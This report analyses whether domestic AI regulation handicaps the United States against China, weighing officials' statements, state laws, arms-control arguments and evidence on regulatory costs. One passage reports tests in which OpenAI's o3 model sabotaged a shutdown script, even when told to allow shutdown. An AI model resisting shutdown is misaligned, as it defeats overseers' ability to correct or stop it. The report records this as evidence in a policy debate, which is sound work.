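# Does regulating AI handicap the state that does it? Rivalry, unilateral rules and verified limits

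## What the dispute is about

A government that restricts its own artificial intelligence (AI) developers cannot count on other governments to do the same. Opponents of regulation often argue that domestic rules therefore mainly weaken the state that adopts them. This report calls that argument the handicap claim. Most of the debate about it concerns the United States and China. Some critics answer that sensible rules do little harm to a country's competitive position, or even improve it. Others think the competition itself is the danger, and want the rivals to agree to limits that each side can check, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

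On 21 May 2026, President Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he wanted nothing that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

The draft order was a response to Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had given a restricted release in April. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about it. The order would have set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government their strongest models up to 90 days before giving anyone else access.

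Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. A comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), lists only two notable differences. The 90 days became 30, and the agencies would consult the Commerce secretary instead of going straight to a lower-ranking official. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Press accounts, such as PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), say the month of testing comes before a model's public release. The wording of the order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs slightly. It gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group that the government and the developer choose together and that gets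 the model early. A further clause bars reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

Accounts of the cancellation differ. *BGR Group mention* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had raised concerns, while *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who told Nextgov that several invited chief executives could not attend. Whatever part these played, Trump publicly justified the cancellation with a brief version of the handicap claim, even though the scheme would have been voluntary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, explained that even a voluntary system could worry the industry because it may later become mandatory.

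### Four premises

Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, expects opponents of regulation to use the same argument against any stronger order and against legislation. Spelled out, it needs four things to be true:

1. The rival will not restrain itself.
2. The rules slow the state that adopts them by an appreciable amount.
3. The ground lost to the rival matters more than the safety gained.
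4. No enforceable mutual limit is available, a mutual limit being a restriction that each side accepts on condition that the other accepts it too.

Whether the premise about the rival's restraint holds depends on what China and the United States have actually bound themselves to. China already has binding AI rules, but such rules don't always amount to the kind of restraint the claim requires. A state can strictly police its chatbots' politics and still let companies train ever larger models.

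Judging whether rules slow the country that adopts them requires measuring how long a given rule delays developers and how large the country's lead is to begin with. A lead is the gap between one country's best models and another's, usually measured in months. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and a rule holds each new one back for 90 days. If developers stop work while they wait, they lose three months at every release, and the lead is soon gone. If they keep training the next model in the meantime, the lead in released models shrinks by three months only once, and the lead inside the laboratories does not shrink. The effect of a delay therefore depends on whether it holds up development or only release.

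How much a lost month matters depends on the kind of contest. The harm from a short delay could outweigh a large safety benefit if the first country to reach some capability gains a lasting advantage, but a delay of months matters little if followers catch up quickly and nobody wins outright. The third premise then raises the question of whether racing is the best response to a rival that races. Writers address this question with models such as the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

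The last premise can be tested against what hostile states achieved when they limited their weapons, and against whether anyone could check a limit on AI. It also depends on whether the leading state wants a limit. In September, days after the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, Trump said he had not wanted to do much with Beijing "because we're leading", and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A mutual limit may be out of reach because the rival refuses it or cheats, or because the leader does not want one. If the leader does not want one, it is hard to argue that the leader has no choice.

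The consequence depends on which premise fails. If the rival restrains itself in the same way, or if the rules barely set the state back, there is no handicap. If the safety gained is worth more than the ground lost, the handicap is real but the rule is still worthwhile. If an enforceable mutual limit is available, the claim may be right about unilateral rules, those that a state imposes on its own side whatever others do, but it would support negotiating rather than leaving AI unregulated. Critics of the claim can therefore disagree with one another. Those who think rules barely set a state back dispute the second premise, which many advocates of verified limits could accept in full.

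### Models, chips and races

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and they usually base it on compute, the computing power (mostly from specialised chips) used to train and run models. Illinois, for instance, counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, regards training compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions to follow capability as the technology changes.

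A government can also try to withhold compute. Export controls restrict the sale of chips, chip-making tools or other technology abroad, and Washington has used them to hold back Chinese AI. In June 2026 it applied them to AI models, with a directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), mentions the directive as a sign that the administration's dislike of regulation has limits. Export controls are rules too, and American companies lose customers because of them. Supporters accept that loss because they expect the rival to lose more.

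In an arms race, each state builds up its weapons because its rival is doing the same. American officials often speak of AI in these terms; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that this competition, unlike a race, has no finish line.

They also worry that talk of a race sets off a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond in kind until everyone is less safe. AI lends itself to this because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker. The June order encourages the defensive use, including for rural hospitals and community banks. But if the Chinese government knew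 only what the model could do, it could not tell which use the US government intended.

### Four kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers measures that impose very different costs, and the handicap claim may hold for one of them and fail for another.

Rules on disclosure and incident reporting require developers to publish how they manage risk and to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. The current American model is California's SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* contrasts it with control or restrictions on capability, which the state chose not to impose. Such a law takes up staff time and causes a company some embarrassment, but the company can still train and release what it likes. The Illinois law lets developers redact trade secrets and matters of national security, which addresses a possible concern that published documents would instruct a competitor.

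Testing before release delays a model that is ready to earn money. The current example is the June order, under which testing is voluntary. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that such testing was a "reasonable idea" but warned that it could greatly reduce innovation and speed. Outsiders have had trouble judging which assessment is more accurate. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and about thirty other groups were still asking the White House to publish the testing framework.

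Limits on the pace or scale of development would, for example, cap the compute that goes into a model or impose a wait before the next one. The current example is a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. No American law on frontier models goes that far. California came closer with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer state bills. Limits of this kind are meant to slow development, so the second premise is true for them, and the argument depends on whether the other three are true.

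Limits on military use restrict armed forces and may not affect commercial developers. In the best-known example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that human beings, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement has no legal force. A state that accepts such a limit gives up an option in war, and that loss should not be measured in months of commercial lead.

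So evidence about one of the four applies poorly to the others. Proof that a six-month pause would give China the lead would not be an argument against incident reporting. Defenders of regulation tend to overlook that the success of companies under disclosure or testing rules does not show that a cap on training would be harmless.

### American rules in December 2026

Nearly all binding American law on frontier models is state law on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees (Center Forward, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise centres on a written, public safety framework that assesses the gravest risks and sets out measures against them. The main practical difference is the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which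 is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that also starts on 1 January 2027. From 2028, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. California and New York had considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it before their bills became law. Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

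The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those laws with a light national one. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress was at an impasse by the end of September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

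CSIS found that the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers more models than any American state law and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Its compute thresholds are lower, and regulators can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

The United States has the White House Accord in place of a federal statute. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Under deadlines set in December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the 31st. Minimum standards for those controls are due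 by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord acknowledges that it may in time make sense to turn these steps into law. On the day he signed it, Trump also promised never to stifle the technology, repeating his reason from May that "we're leading by a lot."

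## The case that rules at home help the rival

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Officials who opposed a slowdown answered mainly by pointing to China.

### What officials said

Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had made that point more directly in a post on X earlier in the year, writing that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. On this view, a lead also protects safety because the leading country decides how careful everyone has to be.

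House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 15 September that a moratorium on AI development was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have serious consequences for national security. He said AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) also reports that he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, though he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another".

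Bessent put the stakes highest, saying at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart shortly before Amodei's appeal that if China pulled away on AI "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later he told Congress that Chinese firms were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. He proposed more American open-source AI as a remedy (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). But he also told AI companies that government "cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

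Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of the companies' motives. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him as finding it "a little bit weird" that so many of them were begging for regulation, which felt to him like "a Trojan horse". His best-known remark on a pause came earlier, in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. He said he did not know whether the United States could pause if it had to, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

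David Sacks made the handicap claim in January 2025, when Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He objected to the bills of late 2026 on different grounds. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that he called the legislation Amodei outlined in November "regulatory capture", which means that an industry's dominant firms shape its rules to suit themselves.

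Politicians elsewhere make the argument too. In the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, the Conservative member Michael Barrett asked what would happen if Canada restricted development and signed treaties with many countries, but Russia or China stayed out. He suggested, in the exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, that adversaries would carry on while Canada could only "watch and hope". He added that Canada might then lack the tools to defend itself against hostile models. This worry applies even to a country that, like Canada, has no lead in AI to lose.

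### Avoiding costly rules and avoiding all rules

These statements support two versions of the handicap claim. The moderate version is that a state should avoid rules that substantially slow its developers, and the strong version is that it should adopt no rules until its rivals do.

Officials who go into detail usually hold the moderate version of this argument. Johnson ruled out a moratorium but said "I think you need independent auditors" and asked for transparency from developers. Illinois has legislated for both, although Johnson did not say that government should make them compulsory. Vance, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that deal with the risks and keep the country ahead of China. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for the same kind of compromise in *The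 New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, with light-touch legislation instead of the heavy-handed kind some new members favour.

Even Sacks wrote in October that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected to the bill treating any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, as frontier. More companies cross a fixed threshold each year as computing gets cheaper, and Sacks expected this one eventually to catch most of Silicon Valley. Raising or indexing the threshold would address that concern, so it is a poor reason to have no law.

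The strong version appears mostly in slogans. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but that same week he conceded that some regulation was necessary, and he had already signed the June order on testing. A serious defense of the strong version has to show either that light rules lead to burdensome ones, the fear Cooksey described in May, or that rules that look light are actually burdensome.

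Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win in AI either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the models that everyone else builds on. China already leads on the second route through open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy reads Amodei's plan as requiring someone to remain in charge of each model and be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once strangers have copied the model. Such a rule could end American open-weight releases without delaying any laboratory, so an estimate of lost months would miss its main harm. The objection applies to a duty to recall models, but hardly at all to incident reporting.

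### Dodge and Hochberg's argument

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) is the most systematic recent defence of the claim. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue mainly against international agreements, but they also expect regulation in general to hurt the United States more than China and do little to ease the rivalry.

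Dodge and Hochberg treat evidence that AI is dangerous as a reason to keep powerful models out of hostile hands. They cite the thousands of software vulnerabilities that Mythos found, and tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

Dodge and Hochberg begin with the law. When the United States signs a treaty, domestic law generally backs it, and American companies more or less comply. In China, the Communist Party stands above the law and can ensure that nobody obeys an inconvenient restriction. They say China has treated trade agreements this way, and they compare it with interwar Germany and the Soviet Union, which broke arms treaties. A treaty with identical terms for both sides would therefore restrain only the United States. This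 argument applies to promises between states. A unilateral rule involves no Chinese promise, so the only remaining asymmetry is that China may have no matching rule.

They also argue that a follower gains when the leader slows down. China trails in foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) and in the hardware to run them, so it benefits from any agreement that holds others back while China speeds up. It can gain even if neither country cheats. Suppose both accept a ceiling that American models have already reached and Chinese models will reach in eight months. The American lead would then disappear in eight months.

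International bodies can also spread the technology they are supposed to control. Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use. Some of what was shared ended up in weapons programmes. They expect the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, to spread AI in the same way, and they regard the proposal as a bid to write the rules.

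Dodge and Hochberg treat Chinese support for AI agreements as evidence that China intends to cheat, but they could equally have taken a refusal as evidence that agreement is hopeless. By that reasoning, nothing Beijing says could count in favour of a limit. They also believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If followers advance partly by copying, a slower leader gives them less to copy, so they gain less from its delay than the argument assumes.

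Dodge and Hochberg say that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. One model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing time, engineers, electricity and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors could not usefully cap any of these, though specialists in verification dispute that.

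Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should deny its rivals the inputs to AI. The West and its allies control most of the advanced chips, the machines that make them and the relevant intellectual property. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on all of these, on access to chips through cloud services and on the movement of skilled people. They cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and believe good enforcement could make it ten. Meanwhile, they want the United States to develop AI "as quickly as possible".

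The last two steps are hard to reconcile. If advanced chips are scarce and concentrated enough for Washington to keep them from China, an agreement could count them. If they are too hard to find and count, denial will also be incomplete, as Dodge and Hochberg report it is. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought to use such chips through cloud services. Their best answer is that denial needs only American and allied cooperation, while a ceiling needs China's. That answer rests on a judgement about politics, and they turn to an older writer to support it.

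### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, spent much of his career criticising nuclear arms control. He published *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* in 1992, a year after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

Gray argues that arms control is possible only between states that do not need it. States want arms control because they might go to war with each other, but the hostility that makes war possible also leads each side to refuse any limit that would cost it an important advantage, and to exploit the limits it does accept. States without that hostility can agree easily, but they were not going to fight anyway.

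Gray argued that the treaties enemies sign do not restrain them in ways that matter. He saw weapons as a symptom of political conflict and thought that limiting them left the conflict unchanged. Dodge and Hochberg apply this argument to the United States and China, whose aims for the world order they consider fundamentally opposed. They add that AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons because military AI is indistinguishable from commercial AI.

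The paradox is persuasive about limits that would shift the balance of power, but much less so about dangers that both sides share. Two governments can be bitter enemies and still both want to avoid an accidental war, or an AI system that neither can control, and they can agree on that without settling their other disputes. The argument also risks being circular, because whenever a limit between rivals holds, a follower of Gray can say that it must have been unnecessary. It has content only if one can tell in advance which limits are needed, and then check whether rivals kept them.

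If Gray is right, the fourth premise of the handicap claim is true and no worthwhile mutual limit is available. That would not settle whether a state should regulate alone, because a government that has given up on an agreement with China may still want its own laboratories to report accidents.

### Why a few months could matter

"Whoever wins AI wins" describes the stakes but doesn't explain why a short delay should decide who wins. In most industries, a company that loses three months can make them up. The usual explanation for why AI might differ is that AI can speed up AI research, so an advantage compounds.

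Suppose the rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If the leader's models become good enough at programming and experiments to make its research ten times faster, it makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in five years. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. A rule that delays the leader by three months at that stage sets it back by as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years.

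Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how this reasoning shaped policy under Biden. Officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

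The case depends mostly on the belief that the leader would gain lasting dominance. In the example, the rival reaches the same acceleration six months after the leader does. The leader's advantage is large but temporary unless it uses those six months to do something the rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or its AI programme.

Compounding happens inside the laboratory, where developers use current models to help build the next ones. A limit on training interrupts this process, but a month of testing before release does not have to. The compounding argument is therefore a serious objection to a unilateral pause but a weak one to most of the rules that American states have passed. It is also awkward for its proponents, because a laboratory whose research runs ten times faster has far less time to notice a dangerous fault.

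Not all of Trump's advisers have accepted the premise. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had refuted, though his judgement now looks wrong. Sacks says winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If the contest is for customers, a month's delay would lose some sales and perhaps some influence, but there is no reason to think it would decide everything.

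### Who gains from the argument

Critics reply that technology companies invoke China to escape regulation, and extensive evidence of this predates the current debate. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) recounts how a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills endangered national security. Former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter, and *Politico* later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. The US Chamber of Commerce cited the race with China to oppose a federal privacy bill.

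AI companies and their investors adopted the method. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, Meta has put more than $85 million into a campaign by the American Edge Project. The group's advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, and even cited it as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

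Lobbyists evidently find the argument effective. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China.

None of this shows that the argument is false. People with an interest in a claim sometimes tell the truth, and Transformer grants that some who warn of a race are sincere. Dodge and Hochberg's reasoning depends on claims about Chinese conduct and about technology that anyone can examine. If interest were enough to discredit an argument, almost everyone in this debate could be dismissed. Vance and Sacks question the motives of the companies that ask for rules. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*,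 the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua questions the motives of both American camps, saying the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Transformer itself discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Amodei, who wants a slowdown, provides some of the best testimony for the handicap claim. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. He also asked for tighter export controls, in which he has an interest of his own, but admitting the difficulty did nothing to help his case for a slowdown.

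The lobbying record justifies some distrust. Companies have raised the same alarm over antitrust, privacy, copyright and AI safety, although these rules would cost them very different amounts, which suggests that the alarm is a poor guide to what any one of them would cost. In the antitrust case, they were also wrong about China. Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook warned in 2019 that China's technology companies were "not going to be broken up", and Beijing soon toughened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. Developers know best how long a particular rule would delay them, but they gain by exaggerating, so their estimates need checking against what has happened to companies that already work under such rules.

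## The case that rules at home cost little or add strength

Some who disagree with Trump and Johnson accept that the United States is in a race with China and should win it, but deny that rules at home get in the way. They say the rules legislators are actually considering would cost little, and that some would make the country stronger.

### Abiri's three assumptions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets out the most detailed version of this case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that giving up regulation for the sake of speed makes sense only if three assumptions hold: the lead a country gains will last, removing rules will speed developers up significantly, and reaching the frontier first will add more security than hurried, lightly governed deployment takes away.

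People who expect a lasting lead point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips and the difficulty of switching AI suppliers. Abiri answers with figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. China nearly caught up on these measures even though the United States had about ten times its computing capacity and almost twelve times its private investment in AI. Abiri attributes this to cheaper training, researchers changing employers and many developers publishing their models.

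These figures are nearly two years old, and they probably understated the gap at the time. When two models both answer most of a test correctly, their scores have to be close, even if one is much better at work outside the test. Which answers users prefer is also a poor guide to which model can find software flaws or do research. Abiri cites the $6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent to train a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, but concedes that the full cost of development was probably much higher.

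Even with perfect figures, rapid catching up has opposite implications, because a lead that will soon disappear is worth less, but a three-month delay also uses up a larger share of it. Abiri accepts that deregulation might be rational if a one-year lead brought decisive benefits, as people who expect AI to speed up its own development believe it would.

The evidence that rules need not slow developers comes mostly from outside AI regulation. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but these were industry standards, not laws. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth in digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. At the US Food and Drug Administration, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced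 user fees and later reforms. A regulator with money and deadlines can evidently work faster, but a ten-month wait before each AI release would still be long enough to erase a country's eight-month lead.

Abiri admits that bad regulation is expensive and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. One review in Abiri's footnotes concludes that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That is better evidence for the claim that rules cost little than for the bolder claim that they make an industry stronger.

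In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that too much American regulation is the reason. His denial is hard to dispute, since Washington has placed almost no binding rules on frontier models, but the lack of such rules does not show what heavier ones would do.

Abiri's last argument is that developing AI quickly without safeguards makes a country less secure, because rivals soon obtain the same capabilities and misuse begins earlier. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Abiri supports this partly with *AI 2027*, an imagined scenario that illustrates the danger without showing that it is likely. Better evidence came on 10 September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, some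 of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used its Claude models in cyber, surveillance and fraud operations and to support weapons development, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). So American progress in AI is already helping some of America's adversaries. Rules on American companies could make that harder, but they would not stop a hostile state from using its own model or one it has downloaded.

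### Ways a rule could add strength

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow the United States or speed it up relative to China.

The most direct benefit would be to make American models harder to steal. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training without paying for it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased weights, and Alexander calls it the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation in force. But a company can comply by accurately describing weak protection, so the law helps only if companies improve their security to avoid bad publicity. The law also doesn't cover what companies give away. Participants in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a discussion on the Effective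 Altruism Forum, pointed out that China often has no need to steal, because some laboratories publish their research and share their models.

Safety advocates also want chips to carry tags that let governments track each chip's location and how companies use it. The tags would help to monitor a future pause and would also expose smuggling. Chinese companies train partly on American chips that reach them through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that smuggling at the usual rate would cut America's advantage in compute added during 2026 from 31-fold to 10-fold. Tracking is useless if nobody follows up the alerts, and the Commerce Department bureau responsible had only about $50 million a year for the job. A location tag would also fail to detect a Chinese company renting time on a chip that is legally in another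 country.

Rules might also speed up adoption. A hospital that cannot judge whether an AI system is safe may put off buying it, and a credible outside check could settle the question sooner. Abiri's closest example is the "regulatory sandbox" of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, in which companies test new financial products under supervision. Participants raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital. These figures reflect investors' decisions, and customers may be harder to reassure. The benefit disappears if the check does not cover what buyers worry about. A developer's published plan for preventing biological attacks does not help a hospital that wants to know how often a model misreads scans.

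A rule could also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. Alexander thinks that even a small disaster, such as malicious AI-written code bringing down a few websites, could affect the AI industry the way the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. Something similar happened to nuclear power in Japan, which had shut down all its reactors within fourteen months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

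If the chance of such an accident with AI is 10% a year, and the reaction would stop development for twelve months, the expected loss is 1.2 months a year. A rule that halved the risk would save about eighteen days a year, but Alexander offers no evidence for his assumption that a rule would halve it. American rules also cannot prevent an accident with a foreign model, which might cause the same panic in Washington. Still, the argument is a good answer to Cooksey's worry that light rules grow into heavy ones, since having no rules could lead to heavy ones faster.

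Finally, a rule could slow the spread of American progress to companies that copy it. *Trump Says US Leads China Substantially in AI Race* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was examining unauthorised distillation by Chinese companies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of compute. The September article that reports his view, *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, also compares the United States to a speedboat towing a water skier, who slows down when the boat does.

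The comparison makes a slowdown look safer for the leader than it is. A skier slows almost as soon as the boat does, but a follower eight months behind still has eight months of American progress left to copy. If the leader stopped today, it could lose most of its lead before the follower had nothing left to copy. Limiting who can use a new model works better, because it gives followers less to copy while the developer works on the next one. Anthropic limited access to Mythos in this way, although no law required it. The benefit would shrink as Chinese companies obtained more chips and relied less on copying.

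### Rules for developers and rules for users

Alexander divides the AI industry into compute, models and applications. He thinks the United States is well ahead in the first two, and that China hopes to win in the third. China's strategy is to be a fast follower, staying close behind the leader by copying and adapting its work. It accepts somewhat weaker models and tries to use them sooner in factories, schools and drones.

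On this view, the burden of a rule depends heavily on who has to obey it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a few very rich developers, and Alexander puts the cost at about 1% of what they spend on training. Colorado's AI Act, as the state passed it in 2024, applied much more widely. It required institutions that used AI to make decisions about people, including schools, hospitals and employers, to assess every year whether their systems discriminated. They also had to notify the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander expects that under such a law some users would give up on AI, and whichever large company has the best lawyers would take over some markets. He concludes that anyone worried about China should worry far more about Colorado's kind of law than California's.

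He does not measure how Colorado's law would affect adoption, and a right of appeal might make people more willing to accept decisions made with AI. The boundary between the two kinds of rule can also shift, as Sacks's complaint about fixed compute thresholds suggests. A duty to recall models would affect every business that builds on an open-weight model.

The ranking also depends on what the countries are competing for. If the winner is whoever puts AI to use most widely, rules on users do the most harm. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the quality of the best model matters more, and so does any delay to the companies that build it. Alexander, who takes this possibility seriously, writes that China's advantage in robots and drones would look much less impressive if American models reached superintelligence first. In that case, the low cost of laws like SB 53 would still be reassuring,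 but an error in estimating it would matter more.

### The quarrel over chip sales

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of not taking the race seriously, because they warn that regulation will let China win yet support selling it advanced American chips. His main example is Sacks, who worked to loosen export controls while serving as Trump's AI adviser. According to the Institute for Progress, the sales under discussion in late 2025 would have cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. Anyone worried about a 1% rise in training costs should worry far more about losing that much of the lead. The accusation does not apply to Dodge and Hochberg, who want both strict export controls and fast development.

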